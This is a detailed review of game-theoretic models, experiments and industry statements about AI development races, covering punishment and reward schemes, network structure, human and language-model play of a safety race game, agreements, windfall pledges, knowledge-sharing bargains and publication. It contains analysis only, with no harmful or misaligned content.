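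In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, the same four researchers let safe developers slow down unsafe rivals, for example by reporting them or refusing to work with them. Punishing a rival also slows the punisher. In a short race, punishment can work even when the punisher loses as much speed as its target. Suppose s = 1.5, W = 100 and each loses 1.125 units of speed. The punisher stops, and its rival slows to a quarter of its old speed. The payoffs imply that the upper threshold falls from 0.78 to about 0.56, because a prize that takes so long to win is worth little per round. If the penalty stops the rival too, the threshold falls to 0.33 and the dilemma band disappears.

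Penalties do harm when the risk is low and a safe developer can slow its rival a lot while losing little itself. The safe developer then wins the race, so safety spreads even below p = 0.33. At p = 0.1, developers in an all-safe population earn about a quarter less than they would if all were unsafe.

Rewards avoid this problem. A developer can instead speed up a safe partner by an amount g, at a cost h to its own speed, and such developers outcompete unsafe ones when

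p > 1 − (1 + g − h)/(3s).

With g = 3 and h = 1.5, one of the cases in the paper, the threshold falls to 0.44. Developers that give rewards remain rare because those that accept help without giving any do even better. The developers that give rewards help safe developers displace unsafe ones in the dilemma band, but when the risk is low, unsafe developers soon take over again, which is better for the group.

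Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes another approach, in which developers choose whether to pledge to be safe and only those that break a pledge face a penalty. Developers that openly choose speed are not punished. In short races this improves the outcome at every level of risk. Both proposals treat needless caution as a serious mistake, but it might do much less harm than too little caution if the danger could also fall on outsiders.

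In these models, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead puts developers on networks, where each races against its neighbours and copies them. On a square grid, where every developer has four neighbours, the results were almost the same. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, unsafe development became much less common in the dilemma band.

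A hub takes part in many races, so its total earnings are large and its neighbours tend to copy it. In the dilemma band, an unsafe hub then earns less because its neighbours are unsafe too, while a safe hub benefits from being copied. This explanation fits the finding that the effect nearly vanishes when each developer's earnings are divided by its number of links.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some hubs always develop safely. In short races, a small number of these committed hubs greatly reduced unsafe development in the dilemma band, with little loss of worthwhile speed when risk was low. In long races, committing only the largest hub, one developer in a thousand, usually made the whole population safe, even when the developers would have earned more from speed.

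This may be relevant to the many firms that build AI products in overlapping markets, but it is less relevant to the few leading laboratories, which are all in the same race and can't learn from the outcomes of hundreds of earlier ones.

### What people did

Elias Fernández Domingos and Han ran the two-player race as an experiment. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and told each pair that they represented rival companies in a technology race. In every round, both players chose SAFE or UNSAFE simultaneously, then saw each other's choice. The payoffs for each round were those given earlier, from the same model without inspections. A safe choice earned 1.0 against a safe rival or 0.6 against an unsafe one, and moved the player one step. An unsafe choice earned 2.4 against a safe rival or 2.0 against an unsafe one, and moved the player 1.5 steps.

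The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk p of 10%, 60% or 90%.

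Two always-safe players therefore expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each, and two always-unsafe players expect (50 + 9 × 2)(1 − p) = 68(1 − p). Mutual safety is better when p is above about 13%, the threshold mentioned earlier. This threshold is lower than the evolutionary model's 33% because the race in the experiment ends at a random time, so speed only helps a player beat the other one and doesn't bring the prize any sooner.

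We can also apply the test for what spreads here. When an always-unsafe player meets an always-safe one, the unsafe player expects (100 + 9 × 2.4)(1 − p) = 121.6(1 − p) and the safe player expects 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. Among imitators who know only these two strategies, unsafe play would spread at risks up to about 66%, so we should see unsafe play at risks of 10% and 60% and safe play at 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled a population with two more strategies that copy the rival after the first round, one starting safe and the other unsafe. When imitation closely follows success, 99% of choices are unsafe at 10% risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%, according to a reconstruction in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026).

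People in the experiments did not behave this way. From the second round on, they chose UNSAFE 64% of the time when the risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The model can roughly match these figures only if copying is nearly random (β = 0.01). At that setting, a player who sees someone earning 50 more points copies them 62% of the time, compared with 50% if copying were completely random. With that much noise, most models would predict a rate close to half, so I don't think the fit is much evidence for the model.

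The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected more safe choices at 90% risk than at 60%, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play. They added the 10% treatment after seeing the first results. It produced more unsafe play than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of the players at 10% risk and 23% of those at 60%. Once the researchers controlled for such differences, the effect of the risk level was no longer statistically significant.

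The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 players:

- **The rival's last move.** The odds that a player chose UNSAFE were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. That is enough to turn a 50% chance into a 70% one.
- **Position in the race.** If both players had just been safe, each extra step of lead cut a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 43%.
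- **The first round.** Players who began with UNSAFE were somewhat more likely to choose it later, though this result is only marginally significant in the fullest analysis.

Of these results, the response to the rival has the strongest support. It weakened and narrowly missed statistical significance when the analysis allowed each pair its own general level of unsafe play. But the players in a pair were strangers, so the most obvious reason for them to behave alike is that they were reacting to each other.

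The effect of position is less certain than the paper's title suggests. It is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out players' first choices. It also reverses for players who had just been unsafe, who became slightly more likely to be unsafe again as their lead grew. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the theory that those who are behind take more risks.

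These are all associations, since nobody assigned players to be behind or to face an unsafe rival, and the stakes were only a few pounds. Still, the results fit much better with people matching each other's behaviour than with people weighing the danger. At 90% risk, people chose UNSAFE more than half the time, even though two players who always did so would have expected 6.8 points each instead of 59.

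### How language models played the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven AI language models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE in 17% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 22%, Claude Opus 5 in 33% and GPT-5.4-nano in 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose UNSAFE 56% of the time.

The models also responded to risk in different ways. The rates of unsafe play below cover whole races for the five models with published figures at each level of risk. The figures for people start from the second round.

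| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitators who follow success closely | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round at 10% risk and in almost none at 90%. Its average unsafe rate of 33% implies that it was nearly always safe at 60% too. Two players who could decide together would choose the same way, because mutual safety becomes the better option for them at 13% risk. Imitators would behave differently at 60%, where unsafe play spreads among them. A model facing its own copy might reason that both will choose alike, but the experiment doesn't show whether Claude reasoned this way.

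No model was a good substitute for people, even when its average was close to theirs. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 sequences of play into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. Both Claude models' games fell almost entirely into two patterns, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average, but about half of its games fitted none of the patterns. Its choices also depended little on its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did.

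Describing the company's executive in the instructions as very keen on risk, instead of very averse to it, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. The human players' measured risk preferences made almost no difference to their play.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which isn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. More capable models would surely do better, but most of the seven are small, cheap versions of their makers' models, so some of their apparent strategies may be habits that have little to do with the payoffs.

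The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models.

| | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% unsafe | 22% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% unsafe | 84% unsafe |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of competitors grew. GPT-5-nano took more risks when behind, choosing UNSAFE 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead, while GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same in every position.

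These races can't isolate the effect of the number of players, because adding players also leaves each one with less income to cover the cost of safety. The players share a market worth 4 in each round, and safety costs each of them 1, so five safe players lose 0.2 each per round. With the same nine rounds and the prize split five ways, players do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe only when the risk is above about 33%, compared with 13% for two players.

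### What a private risk leaves out

In the experiment, players who fall behind are out of danger, however unsafe they have been. At 90% risk, it therefore makes sense to start safe and then stay half a step behind an unsafe rival. Falling behind would not protect a developer from a disaster that harms every developer. Players also can't protect anyone else in the game, so it can't show whether they would choose safety to protect others, or would give up on safety because an unsafe rival might ruin them anyway.

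*To regulate or not* includes a version in which an unsafe developer's setback also wipes out some or all of its safe rival's earnings. In a short race this doesn't change the thresholds, but only because a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has almost no earnings left. A disaster that took more from it than its earnings could change the result. In a long race, sharing the risk helps unsafe development spread, because being safe no longer protects a developer's income from its rival's setbacks.

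Experiments on climate change come closer to a shared disaster. In the original one, by Milinski and colleagues, groups of six people started with €40 each and had ten rounds to put a total of €120 into a common fund. If a group fell short, its members lost whatever they had kept with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%. If everyone had given €2 in every round, the group would have met the target and each person would have kept €20. At 90% risk, people in a group that gave nothing would have kept an average of only €4 each. Yet *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that only about half the groups reached the target at that level of risk. People gave more when the risk was high, but according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups missed the target by a small margin, so they contributed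 most of the money and still faced the danger.

Those groups had an easier task than AI developers would. Someone who gave nothing kept a few more euros but didn't win a prize at the others' expense, and after each round everyone could see what each of the others had given.

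## What would make an agreement better than racing for every developer?

An agreement to slow down works only if every developer does better under it than in a race and no developer gains by breaking it while the others keep it. The common rule in Gan's model easily meets the first condition but fails the second.

### What one month of delay is worth

The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each of N laboratories chooses a share of its computing power for capability research and keeps to it. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Faster research ends the period sooner but leaves less time to build the safety knowledge that makes each later stage less dangerous.

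A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a prize worth Π. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating that rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much a head start matters.

Suppose first that a common rule delays every laboratory by a month. Let V be the resulting fall in the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. Each laboratory waits a month longer for its payoff, which costs it a fraction r, the monthly discount rate. Nobody's chance of winning the prize changes. The delay is therefore worthwhile if

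V ≥ r.

Now suppose that one laboratory waits a month alone. The cumulative hazard falls by only V/N, because the other laboratories' systems are as dangerous as before. The laboratory still pays the full r for the delay. It also loses ground to its rivals, which costs it a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected payoff, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. Waiting is worthwhile if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

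V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The gap between the two conditions has two parts. The first, (N − 1)r, arises because a laboratory that waits protects its rivals as much as itself but counts only its own benefit. The second, κ(N − 1)π, arises because a laboratory that speeds up takes the prize from its rivals, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from this part of the race.

In Gan's main case there are three laboratories, r is 0.25% a month, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. A laboratory that waits a month alone loses 0.25% of its expected payoff to the delay and 2.5% to its rivals. It will wait only if a month's delay by all three would cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule, a cut of 0.0025 is enough to justify waiting. V is larger in this case when laboratories develop faster, so the higher threshold without a common rule leads to a faster race.

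### What a common rule would achieve

Gan takes several starting figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, three companies at full speed get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, and chooses κ to make this an equilibrium. The speed and danger of the three-way race are therefore assumptions, while the other rows of this table are the model's results.

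| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories under the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The best common rule that adds at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

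Under the common rule, which is close to a pause, the laboratories do almost no capability research at first. But in the model their computing power doubles every six months, so by the end of the 69 months, 0.06% of it is more than all they had at the start. Meanwhile, they learn how to make the later stages safer. A politically easier rule, which delays the end of the takeoff by no more than a year, leaves almost half of the danger.

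The figures for two, four and five laboratories come from the version of the model in which the industry's total danger at a given pace is fixed.

If one laboratory adopts the pace of the common rule alone, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The payoffs show why nobody would volunteer. The model's formulas imply the following values, measured in multiples of a laboratory's own business, B:

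| | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to laboratory A | Payoff to each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| All race | 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A slows down alone | 57% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| All follow the common rule | 6% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| A breaks the rule and uses 5% for research | 19% | 2.7 | 0.8 |

When A slows down alone, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. Its rivals' payoffs double, while its own falls. The common rule more than triples every laboratory's payoff, but each would do even better by breaking it, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with very high stakes.

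A laboratory that broke the rule would do best with a moderate breach, at 5% research. It would then finish three years before its rivals and win 88% of the time, so going faster would add more danger than benefit. Going back to 50% research would lower its payoff to about 2.2. An agreement therefore has to deter modest cheating as well as a return to full speed.

A charge on speed could make an agreement better than racing for every developer. The formulas imply that a laboratory would keep to the common pace if it lost about 2.7% of its expected payoff for each month it finished early.

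### Why more safety work doesn't stop the race

A rule could instead require more safety research without limiting speed, but raising every laboratory's safety share to 25% still leaves the 54% chance of catastrophe mentioned earlier. The extra safety makes speed less risky, so the laboratories move all of their remaining computing power into capability research, raising its share to 75%. If that share had stayed at 50%, the risk would be about 46% under the model's formulas.

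This is another case of risk compensation, although here the extra safety still does more good than harm. An agreement that covers safety measures but not speed, like the White House accord of September 2026, doesn't change what a laboratory gains by arriving first.

The laboratories race this hard only when both reasons for racing are present. If the prize doesn't depend on speed, each puts only 0.33% of its computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 12%. If they still compete for the prize but each counts all of the harm its research does to the industry, each puts in 3.1%, and the chance is 33%. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of that harm will accept three times as much risk for any given gain, including a better chance at the prize.

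It is therefore hard to say how much of the race is due to the prize. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39%. Gan reports the average of the two, 65%.

### How much rests on the starting figures

Gan treats the main case's 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed as the upper end of a plausible range, and repeats the exercise with a 25% chance. A common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8%, with 0.72% of computing power going to research. The hurdle for waiting a month is 6.9 times as high for a racing laboratory as for the industry, compared with 33 times in the main case. On average, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap in risk, so the harm that laboratories do to each other matters more in this case.

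The gain from an agreement is also much smaller. By the same formulas, the common rule gives each laboratory 1.7 times the value of its business, compared with 1.4 from racing. The model leaves out the costs of making and policing an agreement, and a laboratory that expected this smaller gain would have far less reason to bear them.

Under some assumptions, no value of κ makes three laboratories choose 50% research. This happens when:

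- the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%;
- the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months;
- more than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful systems in use, and the rest from training new ones;
- a year's pause at the start would leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49%.

At low risk, impatience alone pushes the laboratories past 50%. Waiting gives safety knowledge time to grow, but it also exposes everyone to dangerous systems for longer, which is a serious drawback in a short takeoff. At 50% research, a month's delay in an 18-month takeoff removes 0.108 of cumulative hazard through extra knowledge and adds 0.026 through longer exposure. In a nine-month takeoff, the reduction from knowledge hardly changes, but the increase from exposure rises to 0.064. Laboratories in the nine-month takeoff race at the maximum of 95% if a head start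 matters as much as in the main case, so the failure of the calibration is no reason to expect restraint.

The case for delay depends entirely on people learning how to make AI safer while they wait. If they learned nothing, delay would only add exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the laboratories down.

Gan's common rule is also the best one for the laboratories, not for society, because it leaves out what customers lose by waiting and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

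### Sharing the prize

If developers race because the winner takes the prize, they could agree in advance to give much of it away. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI firms promise to donate a large part of any extremely large future profits. The main aim was to spread the benefits of AI, but Bova and colleagues showed that, in the 2013 model, such a promise also works like a reduction in enmity.

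In their version, the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Let v be the value of a fully donated prize to each firm, on the scale where winning is worth 1 and a disaster 0. If there is no disaster, the winner then gets 1 − τ(1 − v), and a loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τv, where e is enmity. The difference between winning and losing shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e. As a share of the winner's payoff, it is

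e′ = (1 − τ)e / [1 − τ(1 − v)].

When capabilities are public, a developer that leads by Δ therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e′ instead of Δ/e. If the firms pledge the whole prize, e′ is zero and the leader chooses complete safety.

The clause takes effect only if every firm signs, so a firm loses nothing by signing if a rival refuses. This is meant to stop firms from waiting for others to sign. Before anyone knows who is ahead, a firm will accept a full pledge if v is at least its expected payoff from the ordinary race.

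An agreement may need to offer very little to be better than racing. In the running example of the 2013 model (e = 1 and μ = 1.5), two firms each expect a payoff of 0.24 from the race when capabilities will be public, so each should sign if a donated prize is worth at least 24% as much to it as winning. With five firms, 5% is enough. A firm gives up less by signing when the race is more dangerous.

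Gan's model supports this when the danger is high. At a 75% chance of catastrophe, the formulas imply that each laboratory would get 0.8 instead of 0.5 if they all pledged the entire prize to causes they cared nothing about. They would keep their ordinary businesses and be much more likely to survive. At a 25% chance, they would get 0.8 instead of 1.4, so they would refuse the pledge unless a donated prize was worth about a quarter as much to them as one they kept. Even a full pledge leaves the risk at 12% in the main case, twice as high as under the common rule, because each laboratory still ignores the danger to its rivals.

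Bova and colleagues argue that a firm is unlikely to regret signing once it learns that it is ahead, because firms that know each other's capabilities can usually find a clause that benefits them all. For example, if e = 1, v = 0.6 and the leader is 0.5 ahead, a pledge of 62.5% is just enough for complete safety. It raises the leader's payoff from 0.5 to 0.75 and the laggard's from 0 to 0.375. If the leader's safety without a clause would be s, some clause benefits everyone as long as s is below 1 and v is at least s/(1 + s).

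But that compares a new clause with no clause, and the firms have already signed a stronger one. A leader that has pledged everything gets v, but it would get s without the clause. At v = 0.6, it would rather cancel the pledge if its lead is more than 0.6, which happens 36% of the time with two firms and 8% of the time with five. In the paper's main example, which has an enmity of 0.5 and a wider range of capabilities, the leader would rather cancel 72% of the time. An early full pledge is therefore less stable than Bova and colleagues suggest, and the firms would need a way to renegotiate it.

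The most serious problem is that the payment falls due after the race is over. By then, rivals can no longer threaten to speed up, so only an outside authority can make the winner pay. Bova and colleagues accept that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about contractual loopholes, creative accounting and deliberate evasion, and say the clause alone probably can't solve the problem of deliberate evasion. If rivals don't believe the winner will pay, the clause won't make them any more careful.

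The clause could also fail if the winner chooses where the money goes. *A Windfall Clause for CEO Could Worsen AI Race Dynamics*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that a chief executive who controls a huge charitable fund has nearly as much influence as one who owns the money. In the model, if a winner values its own donations as much as profits, and a loser dislikes those donations as much as it dislikes the winner's success, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − e, the same as in a race with no clause.

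The post argues that the clause could have an even worse effect, because chief executives normally own only a small part of their companies' profits and the clause could give them control of more money than they would otherwise have. If all the firms named the same beneficiaries in advance, they would have less to race for.

The original proposal's pledges are also too small to do much for safety. A firm pledges nothing on profits below 0.1% of the world economy, and the rate rises to half of any profits above 10%. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a firm that earns $5 trillion in a year gives away $488 billion, or just under 10%. At v = 0.6, that would raise the safety of a leader that is 0.5 ahead from 0.50 to only 0.53.

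### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could instead compensate its rival for staying out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader does this by sharing knowledge. The deal resembles the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries with nuclear weapons promised to help others with civilian nuclear technology, and the others promised not to build weapons.

In the model, two states make AI discoveries one after another, and any new discovery might be a decisive breakthrough. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something, it shares one older discovery with the laggard, so its lead never changes. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard starts its own research, both return to racing permanently.

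The leader is certain to win and avoids the accidents its rival would have caused. In return, it gives up half the income from each discovery it shares. The laggard saves the cost of research and gets a steady supply of tested technology, but it gives up its chance of making the breakthrough.

When ordinary discoveries are valuable and the breakthrough matters a great deal, both sides prefer this exchange to a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. In Stafford and Trager's main example, the gap must be exactly two discoveries. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race because it could easily overtake, and a leader three ahead would rather race because it will probably win anyway.

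Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach. In the example, the loser of the race suffers a harm of 4 in every later period. If that harm falls to 1, the laggard would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would never offer it, because losing is no longer bad enough to justify sharing what it knows. This is the opposite of the usual result in the race models, where a larger prize makes cooperation harder.

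If ordinary discoveries are less valuable, the bargain can work whenever the gap between developers is large enough, or a developer far behind may give up. If ordinary discoveries are too valuable, the developers race whatever the gap.

The leader could pay the laggard in money instead of sharing knowledge, but that arrangement can fail. Without shared knowledge, the laggard falls further behind each year, until its threat to race is too weak to give the leader a reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and would start racing before then. The leader expects that, so it never begins to pay. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish a broken promise. Money does work in some cases, including some where knowledge doesn't, mostly when discoveries come slowly.

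An agreement can work even if neither side sees everything the other does. A laggard that could do research in secret may not want to when the breakthrough is far away or an accident would do a lot of damage, since the leader already gives it older discoveries. If the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can share one discovery at fixed intervals. That arrangement may eventually collapse even if the leader never cheats, because the laggard can't tell whether a leader that shares nothing is cheating or has gone a long time without a discovery.

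The main objection is that the payment might help the laggard build what it has promised not to build. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek and acquire weapons. One of those studies also found that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a vigorous debate over whether the arrangement built around the International Atomic Energy Agency has done more harm than good.

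This problem is unavoidable in the model, because the bargain is credible only while the laggard could still join the race. The problem may be worse for AI than for nuclear power. Enriching uranium for a reactor is a different task from building a bomb, but the methods that improve a useful AI system may also produce a dangerous one.

The bargain also restrains only the laggard. In the model, the leader carries on towards the breakthrough and can't choose how careful to be. Stafford and Trager expect a leader without a challenger to feel less pressure to cut corners, and in the 2013 model that pressure also falls as the lead grows.

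### Publishing every finding at once

In Gan's third proposal, every laboratory publishes all of its capability findings immediately, so all of them work from one shared frontier. Suppose one laboratory cuts its research by enough to delay that frontier by a month. Every laboratory arrives a month later, and the cumulative hazard falls by the full V. The laboratory loses r through the delay, but its chance of the prize doesn't change, because its rivals are delayed too. It therefore slows down if

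V ≥ r.

This is the same condition as under the common rule, so the laboratories choose the same pace, take 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe. Nobody has to set a speed limit. Publication does better than removing the prize alone because when one laboratory holds back, its rivals no longer carry on without it.

However, the result assumes that laboratories publish their work and doesn't show that they would want to. A laboratory that kept its own work secret could still read everyone else's, and it would gain at least roughly as much as one that broke the common rule, which gets 2.7 instead of 1.6. So the claim that nobody gains by leaving holds only if private research is impossible or brings no advantage.

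Delays matter for the same reason. If findings came out six months late, a laboratory could gain a lead of up to six months, which would raise its chance of the prize from 33% to 44%. Gan presents the result as an ideal case and notes that real releases lag, that laboratories would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read whatever the laboratories published.

Bostrom (2017) raised a deeper objection in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, before the model existed. Openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities could tighten the competition just as advanced AI arrives. A developer might then be unable to win while using any safety method that slows development or reduces performance.

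The 2013 model shows how this could happen. If publication makes all teams equally capable, no team has a lead, and if luck plays no part in the race, teams choose zero safety. Gan avoids this outcome by fixing every laboratory's safety effort and having them all finish together. If laboratories shared every discovery but could still get ahead by skipping tests before release, publication would end the race for discoveries but intensify the race to release.

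Publication also gives new capabilities to people outside the agreement. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of AI systems that affect software security. It finds that public release leads to a "Red Queen's race", in which everyone has to keep improving just to hold their position. It also finds that a temporary gap in capability makes people better off, because protection depends on the size of the gap rather than on the level everyone shares.

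Publishing only safety findings would avoid most of these problems, and Bostrom thinks that kind of openness is probably good in both the short and long run. But it would not stop the race. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept the same pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

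## Which game do real developers' words and actions point to?

Nobody can directly observe the payoffs in a real AI race, so people infer them from arguments about the technology and from what developers say and do. Much of the dispute is about whether a developer would still do better by racing if its rivals held back. If so, the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. If not, it may be an assurance game.

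### Three views of the payoffs

Advocates of racing think that holding back is a losing move whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject this view, say it rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that somebody else is already racing or soon will be. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". In the commercial version of the argument, a firm that slows down just lets a rival press ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, attributes versions of the argument to Aschenbrenner, the investor Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen.

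Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this view as a prisoner's dilemma, but some of the arguments for racing point to a deadlock instead. Advocates also say that AI's benefits are so large that we should want them sooner, and that alignment researchers need capable models to study, so a general slowdown would delay safety too. If these arguments are strong enough, developers do better if they all race than if they all hold back, so they have no reason to make an agreement.

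Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change three of the four payoffs to get an assurance game. After the first two changes, described earlier, a developer whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or holds back. The payoff for racing alone is lower because rivals could steal the leader's models, train their own models on its outputs or sabotage its data centres, and because a leader whose AI improves itself very quickly might lose control of it. The third change raises the payoff from 3 to 5 when both hold back, because countries that cooperate could share safety research and reduce the risk of war.

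That last change is the weakest. The extra benefits come from treaties and joint research, which two rivals don't get just by holding back separately, so the argument partly assumes the agreement it is meant to support. Without it there is a tie, and any small advantage from racing alone would bring back the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to do so.

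In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield don't settle on one game. They list five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate. Suppose a developer thinks its rival will pay for safety with probability p. In the notation used for the four payoffs, it should pay too if

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

Each of the five conditions changes one term:

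| Condition | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The rival will probably pay | Raises p |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both pay | Raises R |
| Low exposure | Paying alone costs little | Raises S |
| Low advantage | Skipping while the rival pays gains little | Lowers T |
| Shared downside | Both lose a lot if both skip | Lowers P |

In a prisoner's dilemma, T is greater than R and P is greater than S, so the inequality fails at every p and trust alone can't help. The other four conditions can turn the dilemma into a different game. Askell and colleagues warn that people can misjudge these terms, for example by focusing too much on relative gains or by believing their interests conflict more than they do. So some developers might be in an assurance game but think it is a prisoner's dilemma.

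### What leaders have said

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange at the start of *Racing to Ruin* and take it to suggest that each firm would prefer to slow down only if its rivals did the same.

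That would be an assurance game, but the answers fit a prisoner's dilemma just as well. In both games, everyone prefers a joint pause to a joint race. The games differ in whether a firm would want to break the pause once its rivals had stopped, and neither answer shows whether it would. Amodei's remark about enforcement points slightly towards a prisoner's dilemma, since firms in an assurance game need to know that their rivals have stopped but don't need to be forced to stop. The answers do count against a deadlock.

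A developer can also say it is willing to pay for safety without giving anything up. If it intends to race, it still gains when its rival believes the statement and slows down. This is true even when the two-developer example is an assurance game, so a developer would say it was willing whatever it planned to do. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa expressed this kind of doubt in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, saying that Anthropic's June proposal for a way to slow or pause development wasn't a genuine call to slow down.

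In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX soon voiced support. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei wrote this. A leader has a selfish reason to favour a common speed limit, because it would help preserve its lead. Support from firms that are behind is a little more informative, because the limit would make it harder for them to catch up. But they too would gain if they got the leader to slow down while they carried on.

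Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic would take some steps alone and others only with other developers. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Amodei left limits on speed to coordination, first across the industry and then between countries. He said this would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. So Anthropic acted alone where that would slow it only a little, but waited for its rivals where acting alone might slow it a lot. Developers could behave this way in either game, but not if they thought holding back was best whatever their rivals did.

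Amodei may also think the game differs depending on the rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants American companies to slow down together, but his view of rival states is closer to that of advocates of racing.

### What developers have done

In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) noticed in August that the leading laboratories seemed to have slowed down at the same time without a formal agreement. They may have been matching each other's restraint, or they may all have been responding to something else, such as the White House's plan to vet the most advanced models before their wide release.

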